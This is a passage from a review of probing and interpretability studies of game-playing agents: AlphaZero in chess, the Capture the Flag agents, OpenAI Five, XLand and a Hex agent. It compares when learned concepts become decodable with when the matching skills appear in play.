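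The simpler material concept, which adds up fixed values for the pieces, shows how the probe can affect when a concept appears to be learned. A probe can compute each side's total from the raw input at any point in training, but the difference between the two totals becomes predictable only after training. A linear probe could compute this difference by giving positive weights to one side's pieces and negative weights to the other's. McGrath and colleagues attribute the early failure to the sparsity penalty, which prevents the probe from using the whole board. The score therefore rises when the network has concentrated the difference into few enough activations for a sparse probe to find, although the activations contained that information earlier.

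Some concepts never became decodable. The number of pawns on the same colour of square as their side's only bishop scored poorly even at its best layer and checkpoint, and a few other concepts stayed near zero throughout. Pawn concepts are overrepresented among these failures, and the sparsity penalty may again be the cause. Other concepts scored highly throughout, either because they hardly vary or because they can be decoded directly from the input.

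McGrath and colleagues repeated the whole analysis on a second training run with different initial random parameters, and they describe the development of concepts in the two runs as remarkably consistent. The timeline is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, they don't quantify how much the timing differed, and both runs used the same network design and training settings.

### Concepts in the value output

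A probe's success doesn't show that a concept has any bearing on what the network puts out. To study this, McGrath and colleagues reversed the direction of prediction. They computed a few concepts straight from the position, collected them in a list c, and fitted weights w and a constant b so that

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

came as close as possible to AlphaZero's value output v. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the range of v. They repeated the fit for successive checkpoints to see how the weights changed.

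When c contains only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, the weights give the worth of each piece. Suppose the fit assigns 0.2 to a pawn and 0.6 to a knight. A knight is then worth three pawns, and an extra knight moves the predicted value from 0 to tanh(0.6), or about 0.54. After 128,000 training steps, the relative weights in AlphaZero settled close to the values that chess books teach.

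McGrath and colleagues used six of Stockfish's terms, rescaled so that their weights could be compared. According to the preprint, material began to influence the fit at 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility followed at 32,000. Space began to influence it late and received a low weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

The journal article adds confidence intervals based on three training runs and dates the concepts differently. The weights for material and space differ significantly from zero by 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility do so only after 8,000 steps, and still grow substantially only from 32,000. The two accounts may be compatible, because a weight can be distinguishable from zero long before it is large. But their dates for material differ by a factor of eight, and space moves from among the last concepts to among the first.

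This method uses only an output of the network, so it can't show whether a concept was decodable from the activations at that point in training, or whether the network uses the concept. A positive weight on mobility means that, with the other five terms held fixed, v tends to be higher in positions where Stockfish's mobility score is higher. The network could produce that pattern by computing something else that usually accompanies mobility.

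### Openings

AlphaZero's policy assigns a probability to each possible move without search. At the start of training, it gives each of White's 20 possible first moves a probability of about 5%, and it stays roughly uniform for the first 25,000 steps. The probabilities of advancing the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) and the queen's pawn two squares (1. d4) then rise quickly. The switch to 1. e4 takes about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the combined probability of four standard replies to 1. e4 rises from 20% to 80%. When both sides have advanced their king's pawns, the network briefly gives weight to both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3 before dropping 2. d4.

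Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, measures how widely the probability is spread across first moves. It is 4.32 bits when all 20 moves are equally likely. After a million training steps, AlphaZero's entropy had fallen to 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three training runs. In human play, entropy rose from 0.33 bits in recorded games before 1800, nearly all of which began with 1. e4, to 1.87 bits in top-level games at the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is loose because the human figures pool the choices of many fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's describe a single program that began by playing at random.

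Different training runs can also come to prefer different openings. In the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, Black's main replies are 3...a6 and the Berlin Defence, 3...Nf6. After a million steps, two of four runs gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%, while the other two gave 3...a6 probabilities of 89.2% and 85.8%. Many players today consider the replies equally good, so neither preference is a mistake. Knowing which general concepts a network has acquired, and when, would therefore probably not be enough to predict which reply it will adopt.

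### Games between checkpoints

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, compared the checkpoints by studying 100 games from each of three pairings: 16,000 against 32,000 training steps, 32,000 against 64,000, and 64,000 against 128,000. He wrote down his impressions before seeing the study's numerical results.

Kramnik thought that the 16,000-step version had only a crude grasp of what pieces are worth and lost material in complicated exchanges, while the 32,000-step version judged material well. It won all 100 of their games. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, he saw the main improvement in king safety. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own, and it lost 79 games, drew 20 and won one. The 128,000-step version could tell better still which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that its opponent had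 sacrificed for an attack, defended successfully and won with the extra material. (The printed score for this last pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, accounts for only 80 of the 100 games.)

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or the game, while positional play depends on long-term advantages. To test this impression, he chose ten openings that lead to tactical games and ten that lead to quiet ones. Each pair of checkpoints then played 100 games from each opening at about one second per move.

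| Pairing (training steps) | Openings | Stronger version won | Drawn | Lost | Estimated Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 | Positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 | Positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

In both pairings, the gap in Elo, the standard rating scale for chess strength, is larger in tactical openings, which would fit with tactical skill developing earlier or faster. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, and it is weak. If a draw counts as half a win, the 64,000-step version scored 89.1% in tactical openings and 87.7% in positional ones, a difference that chance could easily produce in samples of 1,000 games. The difference in the later pairing, 70.6% against 67.0%, is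 harder to attribute to chance, though games from the same opening may be similar and so provide less evidence than the same number of independent games. Positional openings also led to many more draws, which narrow the gap between two players whatever skills separate them.

McGrath and colleagues plausibly suggest that part of AlphaZero's apparent growth in positional skill comes from its search getting deeper. Early in training, the policy is nearly uniform, so the search spreads its simulations over many moves and cannot look far ahead. As the policy rules out bad moves, the same number of simulations reaches deeper. Tactics often pay off within a few moves, so a shallow search can find them, but the benefits of positional play may take much longer to appear.

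### Did the knowledge come before the play?

The journal article summarizes the evidence as a sequence in which AlphaZero first learns the value of the pieces, then rapidly acquires basic openings, and finally refines them over hundreds of thousands of training steps. This sequence does not establish whether chess knowledge formed inside the network before the network could play accordingly, in which case a probe could have given advance notice. Testing this requires comparing probe results with play for the same skill.

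| Skill | Probe on activations | Weight in the value output | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Difference between the sides readable by a sparse probe only after training | Above zero by 2,000 steps, prominent from 16,000 | Crude at 16,000, sound at 32,000 |
| King safety | Sharp rise around 32,000 | Above zero after 8,000, much larger from 32,000 | Better at 64,000 than at 32,000, better again at 128,000 |
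| Standard openings | No probe | No fit | Adopted between 25,000 and 60,000 |

Valuing material and playing openings are different skills. A network that values a rook above a knight but has no preference among first moves has not yet learned to play openings, and has no hidden ability to play them. Learning one skill may well help a network learn another, and McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero could recognise good openings once it had the right concepts. But this concerns the order in which AlphaZero learned things, and finding material represented in its activations would not have let anyone predict which openings it would later prefer.

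The value output gives the earliest date for material itself, and it already influences play because the search uses it to compare moves. Kramnik saw a crude sense of material in games at 16,000 steps, the earliest version he was shown. The probe gives no clear date for comparison because the sparsity penalty delays its success.

King safety looks more promising, because its probe score jumps at around 32,000 steps and Kramnik still saw improvements at 128,000. But he was comparing versions, and a later version can defend its king better than an earlier one that already defends it to some extent. In the games between the 16,000- and 32,000-step versions, errors over material decided the result, so any difference in king safety would have been hard to see. The skill could therefore have first appeared in play before, at or after the jump in the probe score.

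AlphaZero's policy learns to imitate the search, so some skills probably appear in play with search before they appear in the policy. For example, AlphaZero with search has probably been choosing 1. e4 for a while by the time the policy favours it. The opening curves describe the network alone, so they may lag behind how AlphaZero plays in games.

McGrath and colleagues also warn that the step counts depend on their training settings. Training started with a buffer of a million positions from random games, which it used up in fewer than 250 steps. After that, the network generating the games was replaced with the latest version every 1,000 steps. By step 25,000 it had been replaced 25 times, so the late arrival of standard openings cannot be due to leftover random games. However, replacing the network more or less often would change these step counts, so there would be no basis for predicting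 that concepts will form at around 32,000 steps in an agent trained differently.

The AlphaZero study does not include a set of positions that test the probed concepts through the model's play. Lovering and colleagues added such tests in Hex.

### Other chess networks

McGrath and colleagues did not release AlphaZero's parameters, so other researchers have had to apply their method to other models. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* (2023) recommends Leela, whose networks are public, for developing such methods.

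Hammersborg and Strümke (2022) repeated the study of training on a smaller scale in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*. They trained agents by self-play on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards, then probed the checkpoints for four concepts, using 500,000 labelled positions for each. They had no human games to draw on, so they took the positions from games between checkpoints, with some randomness added to the moves.

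On the smaller board, the concepts appeared in an order similar to AlphaZero's. The agent first represented a material advantage, then a threat to the opponent's queen at around iteration 30 of training, and then a possible checkmate at around iteration 50. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that material is the first useful predictor of the result because a beginner playing almost at random wins mainly by having more pieces. On the larger board, material and checkmate were decodable from the start, which they attribute to the larger network and to connections that carry the input forward through the layers. The larger agent's checkpoints therefore cannot show when training produced these two concepts.

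The small agent also shows that an agent can play well even when probes can't decode a relevant concept. Hammersborg and Strümke worked through every possible continuation on the 4 × 5 board and found that perfect play leads to a draw. Their agent drew almost all its games, yet probes for whether its king was in check did poorly throughout training. The 6 × 6 agent did develop this concept, as AlphaZero had. Hammersborg and Strümke think the network had less need to detect check on the small board to tell legal moves from illegal ones. A search that tries only legal moves would also get the king out of check without help from the network.

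Studies of two other engines provide evidence about which concepts a finished network contains, but not about when it learned them. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, examined Stockfish 14.1, which can replace its hand-written evaluation function with a small neural network. They probed the network's input and first hidden layer on 100,000 positions, using the terms of the old evaluation function as concepts. Every concept scored higher at the hidden layer than at the input. The score rose more than fourfold for a term that estimates how winnable an endgame is, but barely rose for the space term.

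Material was again the most important concept. But a weighted sum of all the old terms explained less than half of the variation in the network's evaluations, and king safety contributed much less than it had to the hand-written function. When Pálsson and Björnsson inspected positions in which the two evaluations favoured opposite sides, they found that the old function often exaggerated the danger of an attack that the network evaluated more realistically. They do not conclude that the network neglects the king, because it apparently evaluates king safety in a way that the old definition does not capture.

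Stockfish's hand-written threats term agreed poorly with its network, yet in the inspected positions the network was better at evaluating forks and mating attacks. Similarly, probes of AlphaZero did relatively poorly on Stockfish's threats term but accurately predicted whether the queen could be captured or checkmate was threatened. A low score for a broad, hand-written concept is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the skill the concept is named after.

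Pálsson and Björnsson also cast doubt on one explanation for AlphaZero's one-move look-ahead, which McGrath and colleagues had linked to the training of the policy. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions and has no policy, but its evaluations also reflect threats that would take several moves to carry out, so learning a policy may help a network look ahead but isn't necessary.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probed a chess-playing transformer, the type of network used for language models, with 18 layers and 270 million parameters. The model plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level but struggles at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Probes recovered human concepts with up to 85% accuracy from the early layers but less accurately from deeper ones, much as Stockfish's threats and material terms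 become harder to recover from AlphaZero's later layers. Accuracy also fell on Chess960 positions, so at least some of the probes' success depended on familiar arrangements of the pieces.

In a later paper on the reliability of probing, Pálsson and Björnsson examined the separate question of whether a high probe score identifies the concepts that matter most to a network. In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) summarises their finding that probe scores are only moderately correlated with the importance of concepts.

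## Game knowledge in Capture the Flag agents

Unlike AlphaZero, an agent playing Capture the Flag has to remember or infer whatever is out of view, such as a teammate carrying a flag behind a wall. Jaderberg and colleagues probed the memory of such agents at several points in training. They released the study as a preprint in 2018 and published it in *Science* in 2019 as *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*.

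### The game and the agents

Two teams of two play each game on a new map that the software generates. A player picks up the other team's flag by touching it, and scores a capture by carrying it to their own team's flag, which must be at its base. Players can tag opponents, who then return to their own base after a delay. A tagged carrier drops the flag, which is "stray" until someone touches it. A stray flag returns to its base if a player from its own team touches it, but an opponent who touches it picks it up again. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

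The agent receives an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint 15 times a second and chooses one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, because one signal per game is too little to learn from. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore gave each of the 30 agents its own internal reward, a table of 13 numbers for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. The training procedure periodically compared two agents. If one was clearly weaker, the procedure replaced its parameters and reward table with the other's, and sometimes randomly changed a number by 20%.

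It is harder to tell when a Capture the Flag agent learned a concept than when AlphaZero did, because a Capture the Flag agent can acquire a concept suddenly by copying a better agent, and the reward it gets for each event changes during training.

The agent's memory consists of two recurrent networks and an external store. The fast network updates its state at every step. The slow one updates every 5 to 19 steps, or between a third of a second and 1.3 seconds, at an interval tuned during training. The slow network predicts the range of an internal variable from which the agent computes its actions. The fast network corrects that prediction as new images arrive, and training penalises it for departing too far from the prediction. The probes read the states of both recurrent networks but not the records in the external store.

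### What a probe on memory can pick up

When a probe correctly detects that the agent's teammate has the flag, the agent may be looking at the teammate or may remember seeing the pick-up earlier. The image also includes on-screen indicators of flag status, which may make memory unnecessary.

The agent can also detect from its reward that a teammate has picked up the flag. At each step, the network's input includes the reward from the previous step, and "teammate picked up the flag" is one of the 13 events in the table. Every agent in the population started with a positive reward for it. The network therefore receives a signal of the pick-up even if the teammate is out of sight, and only has to store it in memory until the teammate scores or drops the flag. This is much easier than working out from images what a teammate is doing elsewhere on the map.

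To separate what an agent remembers from what it currently sees, researchers need to compare it with an agent that has no memory. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), a later study of teammates, used linear probes to read a partner's traits, such as speed and competence, from the memory of agents playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its baselines included an agent without memory, a recurrent agent trained with a single partner, and one trained with the full range of partners but unable to influence their behaviour. As the title indicates, the study concluded that agents model their partners only when doing so matters.

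### Two hundred features

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game and asked each at five points in time, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression (a linear probe for yes-or-no labels) to the agent's recurrent state. They balanced each regression so that a rare answer counted as much as a common one.

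The range of 20 frames is short. At 15 steps a second, it lasts 1.3 seconds. If the frames are those of the game itself, which runs at 60 a second, it lasts only a third of a second. "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" therefore concerns the next second or so, and is easy to answer when the agent is already running through the doorway. Questions about the present can require a longer memory, because a flag may have been lying out of view for some time.

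The data set contained 4.5 million game situations, the number one player passes through in 1,000 games. Jaderberg and colleagues split the data by whole games, as Allchin did. They fitted the probes on two thirds of the games and tested them on the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been used for testing. Neighbouring situations are only a fifteenth of a second apart, so the number of games is a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of situations.

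### What the probes found

Jaderberg and colleagues report that the trained agent represented features of the past particularly well. For example, a probe predicted whether both flags were stray with an AUC of 91% for the trained agent, compared with 70% for a baseline agent trained by self-play.

The baseline differs from the main agent in several ways. It has one recurrent network instead of two, trains only against copies of itself and follows the fixed points scheme of Quake III Arena, the video game on which the environment is built. It is also a much weaker player. The gap of 21 points shows that the main agent's memory is easier to read, but with so many differences the reason is unclear. The reward may be part of it. The Quake scheme gives nothing for seven of the 13 events, including being tagged while carrying the flag and seeing the opponents pick one up. The main agents started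 with a reward or penalty for every event, so their memory received signals about the flags that the baseline's reward did not supply.

Jaderberg and colleagues also probed an untrained copy of the main agent and checkpoints of the trained agent after different numbers of games. Even a random recurrent network retains traces of recent images and rewards, so some features should be decodable from it. The study did not probe the current image, test probes on shuffled labels or use a control task to measure selectivity. Its results can therefore show that training made game knowledge more decodable, but not how much of it the agent had to remember.

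During training, the agent learned about its own base first, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag. It learned about tagging and its teammate later. Jaderberg and colleagues describe the early flag knowledge as immediately useful. The order probably also depends on experience, since every player starts at its own base and a beginner may seldom reach the opponent's.

The agents' internal rewards changed in a similar way during training. Early on, the agents received a large reward for picking up the opponent's flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent doubled. These changes, rather than the difficulty of the concepts, may partly explain the order in which the concepts appeared.

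Comparing checkpoints on the same data, as McGrath and colleagues did, is harder with recurrent agents, because a recurrent state depends on everything the agent has seen and done in the game so far. If the data for each checkpoint comes from games it played itself, an early checkpoint that rarely enters the opponent's base will provide few examples of being there, and the probe may do badly for that reason alone.

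### From many neurons to one

Some features could be read from a single neuron in the agent's recurrent state. One neuron was active exactly when the agent's teammate held the flag. Others responded when the agent's own flag was taken or when the agent was waiting to return to play after being tagged.

To find such neurons, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded 100 games against scripted opponents and fitted a rule that outputs "yes" when one neuron's activation is above (or below) a threshold. The fitting procedure picked the neuron and the threshold. The researchers counted the neuron as distinctly selective if the rule was more than 97% accurate. The trained agent had four of these neurons and the self-play baseline had two.

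Raw accuracy can make a rule for detecting a rare feature look better than it is, but this risk seems small for whether a teammate is carrying a flag. A pair of trained agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans, so the agents must have spent a good part of each game carrying one.

The teammate neuron illustrates how the date assigned to a concept can depend on the method used to find it. After 45,000 games, the agent already represented whether its teammate had the flag, but the information was spread over many neurons. A single neuron did not carry it until around 200,000 games. A linear probe, which can combine all the neurons, would detect the concept at 45,000 games or earlier, while a search for single neurons would detect it about 155,000 games later, a gap of a third of the training run. Both dates are valid because they mark different events, and a concept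 concentrated in one neuron has not necessarily become more useful to the agent.

Nobody tested whether the agent uses the neuron. That would take an intervention, such as holding the neuron at zero while the teammate carries the flag and checking whether the agent plays differently. Jaderberg and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each pixel affected the activity of selected neurons, the agent's value estimate and its policy, which indicates where the neurons' information comes from. In one sequence, a neuron that encodes whether an opponent holds a flag was sensitive first to the opponent carrying it and later, after the carrier had been tagged and the flag returned, to the on-screen information.

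The external store offers slightly more direct evidence, because the agent itself retrieves the records. Early in training, the agent retrieved memories formed elsewhere on the map. By the end, once it had found the entrances to the two bases on a new map, it mostly retrieved memories formed at those entrances. Jaderberg and colleagues presume that the entrances help the agent find its way, but they did not test this by blocking those memories.

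### Knowledge beside behaviour

Jaderberg and colleagues also tracked how the agents' behaviour changed during training, using a method that does not depend on the probes. They cut games into two-second stretches of 30 steps and described each step with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as which room the agent was in, whom it could see and who held each flag. A neural network compressed each stretch into 128 numbers, and a clustering procedure sorted the results into 32 groups. Many groups matched recognisable tactics, which the researchers could then count at successive stages of training.

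Early in training, the agents began waiting in the opponent's base for the flag to reappear. Midway through, they very often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but this behaviour then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became prominent towards the end. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own account of the work, also includes ratings that compare the agents with human players.

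| Training games | Reading of the network | Play |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | "Teammate has the flag" spread over many neurons | |
| About 100,000 | | Rating passes that of average human players |
| About 180,000 | | Rating passes that of strong human players |
| About 200,000 | "Teammate has the flag" in one neuron | Mix of behaviours most similar to that of humans |
| Midway | | Following the teammate very common |
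| Towards 450,000 | | Following mostly gone, home defence prominent |

The probe and behaviour records match most closely on the teammate. An agent that follows its teammate because the teammate has the flag must in some way register that the teammate has it. The probe could decode this information at 45,000 games, before following became very common. This timing suggests, but does not establish, that the probe gave advance notice of the behaviour.

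Following a teammate mostly disappeared towards the end of training, although by then the agent had a neuron dedicated to the relevant fact. According to DeepMind, the agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way, for instance by no longer going everywhere together. An agent can thus have the knowledge, and very likely the skill, but not show the behaviour because something else wins more games. The same could be true early in training, when following was uncommon, so its rarity then does not show that the agent was unable to do it. Only a behavioural test in which following is clearly the best choice would reveal whether the agent can do it.

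Agents gained knowledge of their own base first, several hundred thousand games before home defence became prominent. But an agent needs to know its own base in order to score, so this early knowledge did not show that it would later defend the base. The late rise in home defence coincided with a doubling of the internal penalty for letting the opponents capture the flag. This change in the reward could have produced the rise without any new knowledge. Home defence had also appeared earlier in training, since Jaderberg and colleagues describe it as resurging.

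The study includes a behavioural test of cooperation, a version of the game with no opponents in which two copies of an agent fetch as many flags as they can. The main agents, which had never trained on this version, averaged 37 flags per match. Agents without the slow network averaged 23, and the self-play baseline averaged 9. The test shows that the full agent coordinates its movements better than the other two. However, Jaderberg and colleagues report results only for finished agents, and no single probed feature corresponds to the test, so it gives no point in training to compare with the probe results.

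### Did the knowledge come from reinforcement learning alone?

The training procedure never used the answers to the 200 questions, and Jaderberg and colleagues conclude from this that the concepts emerged spontaneously and "purely through RL-based training". But every agent in the study also trained on two auxiliary tasks, which adjust the same network for purposes other than choosing rewarding actions.

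Pixel control is a reinforcement learning task in which changes in the image are the reward, so the network learns which actions would change parts of the image. In reward prediction, the network sees three successive observations and must predict the reward that follows. Half of each training batch consisted of sequences that led to a reward, although rewards are rare in play.

Reward prediction bears directly on the probed features because it trains the network to recognise the scenes that precede rewarded events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, whether or not recognising them improves its play. Testing whether the pursuit of reward is enough to produce flag concepts would require probing an agent trained without the auxiliary tasks, which Jaderberg and colleagues did not do. The baseline had the same two auxiliary tasks, so the tasks alone cannot explain why the main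 agent's probe scores were higher, but they may explain part of what the two agents have in common.

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (2020) treats auxiliary prediction as a source of knowledge in its own right. Its agents explored without a goal while learning to predict the future, and questions about the environment were then used to test what their internal states contained. The training signal from the questions did not reach the agents, so the test could not have taught them any knowledge it revealed. The concepts in the Capture the Flag agents can fairly be described as having arisen without labels for them, from a mixture of reinforcement learning and prediction.

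### Future events in OpenAI Five

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked much further ahead than 20 frames. OpenAI Five is a team of five agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base over about 40 minutes. Raiman and colleagues asked whether the state of each agent's recurrent network contained information about which buildings would be destroyed, and when.

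They trained small non-linear networks, which they called hidden state decoders, on the recurrent state. The label for an event is

yₜ = max(γ yₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ = 1 − 1/900. The label is 1 just before a tower falls and gets smaller the further ahead the fall lies. At roughly 7.5 steps a second, a tower that will fall in a minute has a label of about 0.6. The training data came in slices of 34 seconds, so for events beyond the end of a slice the label used the decoder's own prediction at that point.

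Raiman and colleagues repeated this for versions of the network from different stages of training and tested the decoders on 1,000 games of self-play. Predictions of the team's own successes peaked by version 10,000, while predictions of the enemy's successes improved until the end of training, at version 56,000. Decoders on later versions also recognised events further in advance. Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agents plan 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one game against the champions, a decoder indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it.

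However, a correct prediction need not come from a plan. The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy would destroy, and the enemy's attacks cannot be part of the agent's own plan. The network could evidently predict from the state of the game how it was likely to develop, and this may also explain many of the predictions about its own team.

According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the main paper on OpenAI Five, agents earned reward for damaging and destroying enemy towers and lost reward when the enemy did the same to theirs. Estimating value accurately therefore requires predicting these events.

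A decoder trained directly on the network's input would have been a useful control, particularly because that input contains so much information. At each step, OpenAI Five receives over 15,000 values rather than pixels, and these include the position and health of every visible unit. When an enemy hero goes out of sight, the software keeps supplying the last observation of it and the time since then. The input therefore includes some past information that a Capture the Flag agent has to store in its own memory. A non-linear decoder could probably predict a fair number of falling towers from these values alone, and without that comparison it is hard to say how much the recurrent state adds.

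The trend over training may also have arisen because later versions played more predictably, if the games came from the version under test. Raiman and colleagues avoided this problem in a smaller analysis by feeding one recorded game against the champions to earlier versions of the network. The early versions predicted a lower chance of winning, and the estimates gradually approached those of the final version. Because the game was the same for every version, that change must come from the network.

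### Goal status in the XLand agents

DeepMind's XLand is a collection of three-dimensional worlds in which the agent receives a different goal in each game. A goal combines simple relations, for example "hold the purple sphere, or be near the yellow sphere while seeing the opponent". The agent gets a reward at every step when the goal is satisfied. Unlike a Capture the Flag agent, the XLand agent does not receive the reward as an input to the state that the researchers analysed, so it has to judge from images whether it has reached the goal.

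Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, recorded activations from 30,000 games and arranged them on a map without using labels. They used a Kohonen network, which spreads reference points over a disc so that neighbouring points stand for similar activations, and assigns each recorded state to the nearest point. They then predicted whether a property held in a state from the share of states at the same point that had it. They counted the property as represented if the accuracies on "yes" and "no" cases averaged at least 80%.

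By this standard, the agent represented whether it was in a rewarding state. The recurrent network also represented whether the agent was holding an object and whether the game had just begun. The part of the network that processes the goal represented neither, which is reassuring because neither follows from the goal.

The claim that the agent gained this knowledge spontaneously is weaker here than in Capture the Flag. During training, an auxiliary task required the network to classify whether each relation relevant to its goal was true, and the simulator supplied the correct answers. Simple logic then determines from those answers whether the goal is satisfied, which is the property the map revealed. However, the agent still had to infer the relations from images.

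The map did not show whether the agent tracked all the relations in its goal, including those in alternatives it was not pursuing. Stooke and colleagues infer that the agent attends mainly to the option it is following. That may be right, but the auxiliary task should have encouraged the network to track the other relations too, and a two-dimensional map may be too coarse to show them. The map preserves only the largest differences between states, so relations that matter little to the agent's current course could leave no visible pattern on it and still be decodable by a linear probe, which searches all the activations for a direction that matches a given label.

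## Whether Hex skills appear first in play or in the network

Unlike the studies of AlphaZero and Capture the Flag, the Hex study by Lovering and colleagues probed an agent for concepts and also tested how it handled the same concepts in play. The concepts were nine patterns that human players learn, and the researchers repeated both measurements throughout training. They conclude that play improves before the concepts become easier to decode. This conclusion depends heavily on whether "play" includes search and on how large an improvement must be to count.

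### Hex and the bridge

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board of hexagonal cells, nine cells by nine in this study. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain of pieces, and White tries to connect left to right. Pieces never leave the board, and a draw is impossible. Black moves first and wins with perfect play.

A player who extends a chain one cell at a time is easy to block, so good players use patterns that guarantee a connection. The simplest is the bridge, which consists of two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells, A and B, between them, each touching both pieces. If the opponent takes A, the owner takes B, and vice versa. The owner can therefore leave the cells empty until the opponent plays in one of them and still connect the pieces.

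Seven of the nine concepts help the player who owns them. Five of these are the bridge, three larger interior patterns (the crescent, the trapezoid and the span) and an edge pattern, which guarantees a connection between a piece and the side of the board. The other two of the seven concern ladders, in which an attacker advances cell by cell and the defender must block every step. In a bottleneck, the defender keeps blocking and eventually completes a chain, while in an escape, a piece already in the ladder's path lets the attacker break through.

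The remaining concepts are dead cells and captured cells, both of which are a waste of a move to fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it. Captured cells are empty cells that effectively belong to one player, because if the opponent moves into one, that player can reply with a move that makes the opponent's piece worthless.

The agent came from an earlier study by Jones of how playing strength depends on computing power. It combines a network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. The network has eight layers of 512 units and receives the board as a plain list of cells, so it has to learn which cells are neighbours. Using 64 search simulations per move, the agent won 92% of its games as Black against MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to this size. A perfect player would have won all of those games. Lovering and colleagues report using 21 checkpoints from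 the agent's training, although their supplement lists 20.

### Probes and forced positions

The probes used two versions of each pattern. In the long-term version, the pattern stands apart from the edges, and using it does not win the game at once. In the short-term version, chains join the pattern to the edges, so using it wins. For each concept, Lovering and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer and on the raw board, with about 2,000 training boards and 500 test boards. They report selectivity, with scrambled boards as the control.

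Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions per concept for the behavioural tests. In the tests of the seven helpful patterns, the agent wins if it answers the opponent's moves as the pattern requires and loses otherwise. The positions have to be this strict because training rewards a win equally whether it takes two more moves or twenty, so the agent doesn't favour quick wins. From one position that Black had already won in effect, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent that can use a bridge might therefore still play elsewhere in an easier position. When Lovering and colleagues relaxed the tests so that the defender was not connected, pass rates fell.

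To build a test for the bridge, they start with two black pieces and the empty cells A and B between them, and move this pattern to a random place on the board. They then add black chains from the upper piece to the top edge and from the lower piece to the bottom edge, and white chains from the left and right edges to either side of the gap. They add only as many random pieces as they need to make the position legal.

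White then plays A, threatening to complete a chain from left to right by playing B next. If Black plays B, the two black pieces connect, which completes Black's chain from top to bottom and wins the game. If Black plays anywhere else, White takes B and wins. When the chains are as short as the board allows, Black has 65 empty cells to choose from and only B is correct, so a player moving at random would pass about 1.5% of the time.

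Dead and captured cells need a different test, since no single move wins the game. The agent plays both sides from a board that contains such a cell, and passes if it never fills the cell.

### What the agent learned

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven helpful patterns to win. Probes detected the short-term versions with high selectivity and the long-term versions with slightly less. In the trained network, the long-term versions were clearest in the middle layers and the short-term versions in the final layers. Lovering and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. One is that recognising a short-term pattern requires information from the whole board, which takes more layers to combine. The other is that short-term patterns determine the next move directly, so they may have to be represented close to the network's output.

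The design of the boards suggests a third possibility. On a short-term board, one player is about to win, and the network has to detect this to estimate the result. A probe on a late layer may therefore pick up the approaching win as well as the pattern that produces it.

The agent did worst on the negative concepts. Their selectivity was lower, and even at the end of training the agent wasted a move in 25% of the tests. As in chess and Capture the Flag, the agent may have knowledge that does not show in its play, so these failures are ambiguous. An agent that has already won loses nothing by filling a dead cell, so it could recognise the cell as dead and fill it anyway. The low selectivity suggests that the agent often does not recognise dead cells. Recognising them rarely changes the result, so training does little to reward it.

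Lovering and colleagues also examined whether the network learns the layout of the board before it learns the patterns. They compared the first-layer weights attached to each cell for every pair of cells. In the trained network, the cells with the most similar weights were almost always neighbours on the board. This match began to improve only about halfway through training and was nearly complete at the fifteenth of 20 checkpoints. The bridge and the larger patterns developed over much the same period, so the agent did not master the layout before learning the patterns.

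### Search, policy and probe

The agent with search began to improve on the tests about halfway through training, and the policy without search improved later. Lovering and colleagues point out that the network could instead have learned the patterns from its training to predict the game's result, before the search used them.

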